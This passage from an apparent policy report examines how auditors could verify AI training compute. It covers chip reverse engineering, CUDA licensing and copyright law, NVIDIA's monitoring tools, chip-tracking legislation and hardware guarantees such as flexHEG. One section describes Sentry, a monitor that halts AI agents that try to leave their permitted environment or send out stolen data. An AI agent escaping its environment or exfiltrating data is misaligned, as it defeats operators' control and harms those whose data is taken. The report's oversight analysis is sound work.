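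The documentation also allows a simple consistency check. The 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers and the 910C doesn't, so if an operator declared that it had trained a model in that format on 910Cs, it would have misstated either the format or the chip.

Recovering the native encoding would take more work. Huawei's assembler can turn PTO text directly into a binary, so a researcher could compile pairs of programs that differ in a single operand and see which bits change. This resembles the early work on NVIDIA's chips, but PTO text, unlike a disassembler's output, doesn't describe the native instructions one by one. The researcher would have to separate the encoding of each instruction from anything the assembler added. They would also need an Ascend chip to check the results, and Ascend chips are hard to get outside China.

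### Apple's Neural Engine and Google's Edge TPU

Apple documents almost nothing about its Neural Engine, but millions of people own one, and outsiders had worked out much of its design by 2026. The engine is a matrix accelerator that Apple has built into iPhone chips since 2017 and Mac chips since 2020. The M1's version performs about 12 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, compared with the A100's peak of 312 trillion. Nobody is likely to audit one for training compute, but the work on it shows how much reverse engineering can reveal without the maker's help.

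Apps normally use the engine through Core ML, Apple's machine learning framework. Core ML divides a model among the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine and doesn't report which of them did the work, so researchers had to bypass it. According to *ANEForge* (2026), developers of the open-source project tinygrad extracted compiled programs in 2020–2021 and sent them to the engine through Apple's private driver interface. This interface required a special permission, so they patched the check and gave the permission to their Python interpreter. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, the blogger maderix used private interfaces to measure an M4 at 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and 2.8 watts.

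In his guide *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) found that an ordinary program needs no special permission to call the private runtime that Apple's own software uses. The *Methodology* chapter of the guide's online edition describes the methods he combined to see what happens below that runtime.

He first inserted a library that intercepted calls to the kernel driver, much as Gu and colleagues did with OpenSSL. The library showed the input and output buffers passed to the driver, but not what the driver did with the program. He then decompiled the runtime, compiler, driver and firmware. Apple ships the M1's firmware unencrypted, so he could decode all 93 commands the host can send to it.

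Finally, he lowered the boot security of an M1 he was willing to wipe and placed more than 100,000 tracing points in the operating system kernel, about 1,800 of them in the engine's driver. The trace captured a program's final form, which exists only in memory. Its main part is a list of 44-byte records. Each record writes to a register and connects a buffer to one of the units that move data, so the program is more like a list of hardware settings than SASS.

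This design should make operations easy to count. The compiler fixes the sequence of operations in advance, and the program can't change that sequence based on the data it processes. An auditor could count the operations in one run from the compiled program alone, then multiply by the number of runs. For an NVIDIA kernel, the auditor also needs the arguments of each launch.

Bryngelson tested the arithmetic the way researchers tested tensor cores. He had the engine add 16,000 ones. Rounding would have stopped a 16-bit running total at 2,048, but the engine returned the exact sum, so it must keep the total in a wider format.

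Other experiments showed that Apple's own data can be misleading. The engine's hardware tables list three-dimensional convolution, and the compiler recognises it, but the operation never runs on the engine. Apple advertises 16 cores for the M1's engine, while the compiler divides work among four. Bryngelson therefore counts an operation as supported only after he has compiled and run it. An auditor should be equally careful with capability lists for other chips.

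Bryngelson could see the program write to registers but couldn't name them, because their addresses change each time a program loads and the firmware contains no list of names. He couldn't time individual operations at the register level. He decoded compiler settings for 28 targets but measured only the M1 and M5, and did the deepest tracing only on the M1. His power figures come from Apple's estimates rather than a meter. Training runs with the same random seed reached final accuracies within 0.001 of each other on the two chips, which is much weaker than a bit-exact match. A macOS update could break his access at any time.

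An auditor can learn something from physical measurements even without access to the software. *No TPU Left Behind* studies the Edge TPU, Google's small inference chip for embedded devices, through its electromagnetic emissions. Google doesn't publish the chip's layout, so the researchers used a motorised table to move a probe across the package while a model ran. They found an emissions hotspot, fixed the probe there and recorded each inference, using a signal from the board to mark its start and end. Unlike a current clamp, such a probe can focus on one part of a chip. However, the probe would be difficult to use on a data-centre accelerator under a cooling plate, and an auditor couldn't rely on a start signal that the operator controls.

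### What makes a chip decodable

An auditor can do part of the work without the chip. Gai learned the encoding of NVIDIA's Rubin from a software preview, and AMD's instructions can appear in LLVM before a chip launches. But the auditor needs the hardware to find out whether an instruction runs at all, how long it takes and how the chip rounds. A rented chip is enough for these tests, but to make reference recordings with a current probe, the auditor has to own a chip or visit the data centre.

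A maker that uses its own chips also has a head start. Jouppi and colleagues say Google benefits from having tuned models ready when a new TPU appears, while outside developers can begin only after a chip's release. An auditor would also have to wait for the release, so Google could finish a training run on a new TPU before anyone outside had studied one.

A large collection of compiled programs helps most where the maker distributes ready-made libraries, as NVIDIA does. Toulme explains that the TPU compiler generates code for each program instead of using a library of prepared patterns. A researcher can compile as many TPU samples as their computing resources allow, but the samples will contain only the instructions that the test programs need. Gai's encoder still had gaps after learning from thousands of NVIDIA files, and an operator's private kernels could reveal more gaps.

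When a chip has no disassembler, other sources can supply the same information. AMD's specification, the TPU compiler's printed output and Apple's decompiled compiler have all served this purpose. The last two could become unavailable, because Google could remove its undocumented options in the next release and Apple could encrypt more of its software.

How often an auditor has to repeat this work depends on how much changes between chip generations. TPU encodings change every generation, but Ironwood still has the basic layout of the TPU v2, so an auditor who has studied one TPU at least knows which units to look for in the next. Huawei keeps PTO stable, so what an auditor learns about PTO programs stays useful, but what they learn about the binaries may not.

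If a maker kept both a chip and its compiler to itself, none of the decoding methods would work. The auditor could still measure the chip's power and estimate total compute from the hardware. But that estimate would rely on the maker's claimed peak rate, which the auditor could not test without a chip of its own.

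## Vendor secrecy, licences and the law

AMD publishes its instruction encodings, so a chip maker can evidently disclose that much and stay in business. If NVIDIA did the same, an auditor could skip much of the work described in earlier sections. NVIDIA has plausible reasons not to publish its interface, but most of them don't apply to explaining it to an auditor.

### Why a vendor would keep an interface private

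One reason for the secrecy is that it leaves NVIDIA free to redesign its chips. Customers who write for PTX don't notice when NVIDIA changes the machine code, SASS, as it did for every instruction on later Kepler chips. If they wrote SASS directly, each such change would break their programs. But an auditor only needs a description of the chips already in the data centre, which NVIDIA could provide without promising anything about the next generation. NVIDIA already warns customers in its CUDA licence that software updates may be incompatible with earlier versions.

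Trade secrets are a stronger reason, but how strong depends on what the auditor asks for. The bit layout of SASS is hardly secret now that Gai and others have recovered it, and a rival chip maker has more money for such work than a university. US trade secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. To count operations, an auditor needs the encodings, the matrix size of each instruction and exact definitions of the counters, which describe what the chip does rather than how its circuits work. Exact replay also requires the rounding rules and the way cuBLAS chooses kernels, which are closer to NVIDIA's know-how. Checking the firmware would require its source code, which NVIDIA has the most reason to protect.

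Secrecy can also help security. A public list of hidden registers like those Zhu and colleagues exploited would help an operator who wants to cheat. But without the list, an auditor can't rule out an attack through those registers. NVIDIA could share the list with auditors in confidence, and would never need to share its signing keys. The remaining risk is a leak, which becomes more likely as the number of auditors grows.

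The last reason is software lock-in. Companies with years of CUDA code are reluctant to buy other chips because they would have to rewrite that code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, NVIDIA's online licence terms have prohibited running CUDA software on other hardware through translation layers since 2021, and NVIDIA later added a warning about this to the files CUDA installs. The apparent targets were ZLUDA, a project that lets CUDA programs run on other makers' GPUs, and some Chinese GPU makers. An auditor doesn't want to sell a competing chip and could easily promise not to use the documentation for one.

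NVIDIA has already tried limited disclosure. According to Mesa, Red Hat holds NVIDIA latency documents under a confidentiality agreement. A developer can get a number needed for an open-source compiler while the documents stay private. An auditor could use a similar arrangement to ask, for example, whether the two bits of DEPBAR that nvdisasm omits have any effect.

### What the CUDA licence prohibits

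Without such an arrangement, an auditor has to consider the CUDA licence, which also covers NVIDIA's display driver. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), supplied with CUDA 13.3, prohibits users from attempting to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any part of the software development kit, with no exception in the clause for research or audits. Other licence terms from NVIDIA (2024) make an exception where the law requires one, whereas the CUDA licence has a general provision that limits any unenforceable clause to what the law allows.

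A second clause prohibits reverse engineering the SDK's output, such as kernels that a customer has compiled, in order to translate it "to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Reading such a kernel for other purposes therefore seems to be allowed. A third clause prohibits bypassing any encryption or security mechanism in the SDK.

| What the auditor does | How the licence seems to apply |
|---|---|
| Disassembles a kernel that the operator wrote and compiled | Allowed, unless the purpose is to translate it for another maker's chip |
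| Disassembles a kernel from cuBLAS | Prohibited if read literally, although NVIDIA supplies the disassembler |
| Decompiles ptxas | Prohibited |
| Decrypts the tables inside nvdisasm | Prohibited by two clauses |
| Modifies the open kernel modules | Allowed, because their own open-source licences take precedence |
| Runs test kernels to measure timing or rounding | No obvious restriction |

The second row matters most, because an ordinary matrix product such as `y = x @ w` usually runs a cuBLAS kernel. NVIDIA documents a tool that extracts and disassembles every CUBIN in a program, so it presumably allows customers to use the tool on programs that contain NVIDIA's own libraries, but the licence doesn't explicitly permit this.

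Some auditing methods also resemble the translation that NVIDIA wants to prevent. Zhao and colleagues ran lifted kernels on a CPU, which is a non-NVIDIA platform, although they weren't trying to replace NVIDIA's chips. Cankaya's emulator probably carries less legal risk, because it imitates a GPU's arithmetic without translating the kernels.

An operator has more to lose than an auditor from breaching the licence. If someone violates NVIDIA's intellectual property rights, NVIDIA can end the licence immediately, and the licensee must then stop using the software and destroy all copies. A company is responsible for what its employees and contractors do with the software. It may share its copy only with those who work on its behalf, which may exclude an auditor sent by a regulator. An operator could therefore cite the licence as a reason to keep reverse-engineering tools off its machines, and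 the auditor would have to do the reverse engineering in their own laboratory.

### Copyright law in the US and Europe

Disassembling a program involves copying it, which can infringe copyright. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court held that this copying is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected, functional elements and there is a legitimate reason to do so. The same court applied this reasoning in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) to a company that copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing an emulator. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines of Java's programming interface was fair use. Auditors seem to have a better case than these companies, which all used what they learned or copied in commercial products.

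Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim but not against a claim for breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court enforced a licence's ban on reverse engineering even though copyright law might have permitted the reverse engineering. That decision doesn't bind the courts in Santa Clara County, California, where the CUDA licence requires disputes to be heard, but a judge there could follow it.

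A separate US law, Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It could apply to the encrypted tables in nvdisasm, though it is debatable whether encryption controls access to a program that anyone can download and run. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed an exemption for good-faith security research for three years. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, and must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The exemption fits someone looking for a back door in a GPU's firmware, but doesn't clearly fit someone counting FLOP for a reporting law. In the same proceeding, the Librarian refused a new exemption for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI.

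EU law gives auditors firmer rights, but for narrower purposes. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive lets anyone entitled to use a program observe, study and test how it works while running it normally. Article 6 permits decompilation without the owner's consent, but only to obtain information needed to make another program work with the original. Article 8 voids contract terms that take away these rights.

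Timing experiments, rounding tests and most driver tracing should fall under Article 5(3). Decompiling ptxas to write a compatible assembler might fall under Article 6, but decompiling it to check an operator's declaration probably would not. Article 6 also forbids using information from a permitted decompilation for other purposes.

The outcome of a dispute over reverse engineering can depend on where the case is heard. World Programming, a British company, studied SAS Institute's statistics software to write a program that could run the same scripts. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a licence can't stop a customer from studying how a program behaves, and noted that World Programming had not decompiled SAS's software. In 2017, a US appeals court found that World Programming had breached the licence's ban on reverse engineering, and upheld damages of about $79 million on claims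 that also included fraud. An auditor who published results in both places could face similarly conflicting rulings.

### Researchers and regulators

An independent researcher has only these defences, and the same would probably be true of a private firm that a developer hired for the annual audit in Illinois. A US government agency has more protection, because Section 1201 doesn't apply to lawfully authorised investigations by federal, state or local officials, or by their contractors. The agency would still have to address the licence's restrictions, which NVIDIA says bind the US government too.

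In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission request documents from a model's developer, request access to the model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers apply to the developer, which can't hand over an explanation of SASS that NVIDIA never gave it. To get that explanation from NVIDIA, the Commission would need the company's cooperation or a different legal power.

No court appears to have ruled on reverse engineering GPU machine code for an audit, so it is unsettled whether disassembling cuBLAS with NVIDIA's own tool breaches the licence, whether an audit is fair use, and whether the licence's choice of Delaware law would affect an auditor's rights in Europe. Researchers have published assemblers for NVIDIA's chips since 2011, and NVIDIA doesn't seem to have sued them. It might be less tolerant if an audit's results could lead to a fine for one of its largest customers.

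### What NVIDIA offers instead

NVIDIA's main alternative is Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring data-centre GPUs. The customer installs an open-source agent on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects data about the host, the GPUs and their network connections without changing any settings, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. The customer can view the chips' condition on a dashboard. The agent also requests an attestation report from each GPU, and NVIDIA's service checks these reports daily or on demand. This works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it would not cover the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example.

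The software was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was therefore unlikely to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the stated purpose, which is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

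*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than twice the 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues associate with a single training run at the American threshold. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how location will be checked, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has also disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for ignoring the requirement.

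NVIDIA's hardware-security announcement at a Berlin conference in October 2026 addressed a different problem, how to control AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The system it presented includes Sentry, monitoring software first launched in September. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and data. NVIDIA says Sentry stops an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted software environment.

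According to Schilling's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* (2026), Sentry monitors the agents' communications, not the GPU's calculations, and the operator sets the rules. It could therefore stop an agent from sending out stolen data, but it isn't designed to show an auditor whether the GPU was training a model.

| Product | What it reports | Who receives the report | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
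| Fleet Intelligence: monitoring | Power, temperature, utilisation, errors, location | The customer and NVIDIA | The agent's source code, but not whether the readings are genuine |
| Fleet Intelligence: attestation | Whether firmware and configuration match NVIDIA's records | The customer and NVIDIA | The signatures, if the customer shares the evidence |
| Sentry | Agents that break the operator's rules | The operator | Only what the operator chooses to show |

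An open-source agent lets outsiders see what it is supposed to collect. But an operator can change the code, and NVIDIA describes signatures only for evidence about firmware and configuration, not for power or utilisation data. An auditor would also have to get the data from the operator or from NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in its customers passing an audit.

### Back doors and the location of chips

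NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors, according to Converge Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that NVIDIA could not switch off its GPUs if it discovered through the software that someone had smuggled them to China.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

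While the firmware is closed, outsiders can't confirm NVIDIA's denial that its chips contain a back door. Reverse engineering could reveal one, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. NVIDIA could make its denial more convincing by letting inspectors accepted by both countries read the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and compare the result with the signed version on the chips. The inspectors would still have to trust the chips' circuits, which this comparison doesn't check.

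The US Congress has moved towards requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply to advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, such as periodic inspections. Rehman objects that an operator who can predict an inspection can prepare for it.

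In the strictest option, the chip would have to respond to a signal. An auditor could time the reply to limit how far away the chip can be. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't speed it up. The chip must sign the reply with a key that never leaves it. Otherwise, a computer closer to the auditor could reply in its place.

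The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found the signal-based method to be the cheapest option.

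By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

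The law would help an auditor of training compute with one problem from the earlier example, the chips missing from the operator's list. It would help only with exported chips and would reveal where they are, not what they compute. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches.

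### Three ways to give auditors more

Neither NVIDIA's products nor the Chip Security Act provides what an auditor needs to find out what a chip computed. Vendors could explain their interfaces to accredited auditors in confidence, build chips that sign their own readings, or allow independent hardware beside the chip. The third idea is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

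| | Confidential documentation | Signed telemetry | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff and legal work, but no new hardware | New firmware for existing counters; new circuits for more secure ones | Unknown; the designers aim for 1–2% of system cost in typical cases |
| Readiness | Possible now | Some counters exist, but secure metering still needs research | 3.7–7.9 years if built into chips; possibly less as an add-on |
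| Main objection | Outsiders can't check the vendor's answers | The auditor has to trust the vendor's firmware and keys | The security and effect on speed are unproven |

Confidential documentation would be the quickest to arrange, as the agreement with Red Hat suggests. It would also remove most of the legal risk, because NVIDIA could permit the auditor to disassemble its libraries. But the auditor might be unable to publish the reasons for a conclusion, and a company accused of breaking the law would want to see them. The documents could also contain errors or omit something important. An auditor should therefore test a sample of the documented behaviour on a chip, much as Mesa's developers test their understanding of instructions. Documentation also would not stop an operator from falsifying a trace.

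Signed telemetry would address that problem. Each chip would keep a running total of its matrix instructions and sign it together with its identity and a random number chosen by the auditor. The auditor could read the total before and after a training run and subtract. In the worked audit, each H100 would execute about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ of the largest 16-bit matrix instructions in 60 days at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a 32-bit counter would overflow about every six seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take more than 700 years to overflow. The chip would also need separate totals for each instruction shape and number format, and would have to preserve them across restarts. These totals would reveal almost nothing about the model or NVIDIA's circuits.

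The H100 already counts FLOP and instructions, according to an analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Purpose-built circuits would be safer and need not take much space. One proposal puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would add less than 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

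Such mechanisms would take much longer to develop than a firmware update. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for them to become widespread enough. The readings would also be signed with a key that NVIDIA installed, so they would be no more trustworthy than NVIDIA's attestation reports.

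*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system meant to avoid this dependence on the vendor. A "guarantee processor" with an open-source design monitors how the accelerator is used and checks whether the work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects it from physical tampering. In the most robust version, the processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so the auditor doesn't have to trust what happens inside. The processor could confirm that the rules were followed without showing anyone the developer's code or data.

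The processor would be hardest to bypass if it were part of the accelerator, but this would require the manufacturer's help and couldn't protect existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive for frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, most frontier training would move to the new hardware between late 2030 and late 2034, well after the authors' target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

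An add-on would be faster. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the accelerator's network card, or plugging a device into a free slot on the server to read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA supports such access for other companies' devices, but its confidential computing mode currently blocks it, so the second option might still need NVIDIA's cooperation. BlueField-4, a separate processor, can already monitor a server's traffic and enforce rules. However, an audit needs a processor that neither NVIDIA nor the operator controls, and NVIDIA makes BlueField-4 while the operator writes its rules.

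The cost of flexHEG remains uncertain. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support, but these figures don't estimate what the hardware would actually cost. Ansari points out that nobody has established how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor, and that this processor would be a single point of failure.

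Some versions would also permanently disable an accelerator if someone tampered with it. A government that already suspects American chips of containing kill switches is unlikely to accept such a version willingly. For checking past work, though, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible evidence, so a version for that purpose wouldn't need to disable anything. Both sides could inspect its open design, but they would still have to verify that the factory had built the processor to that design.
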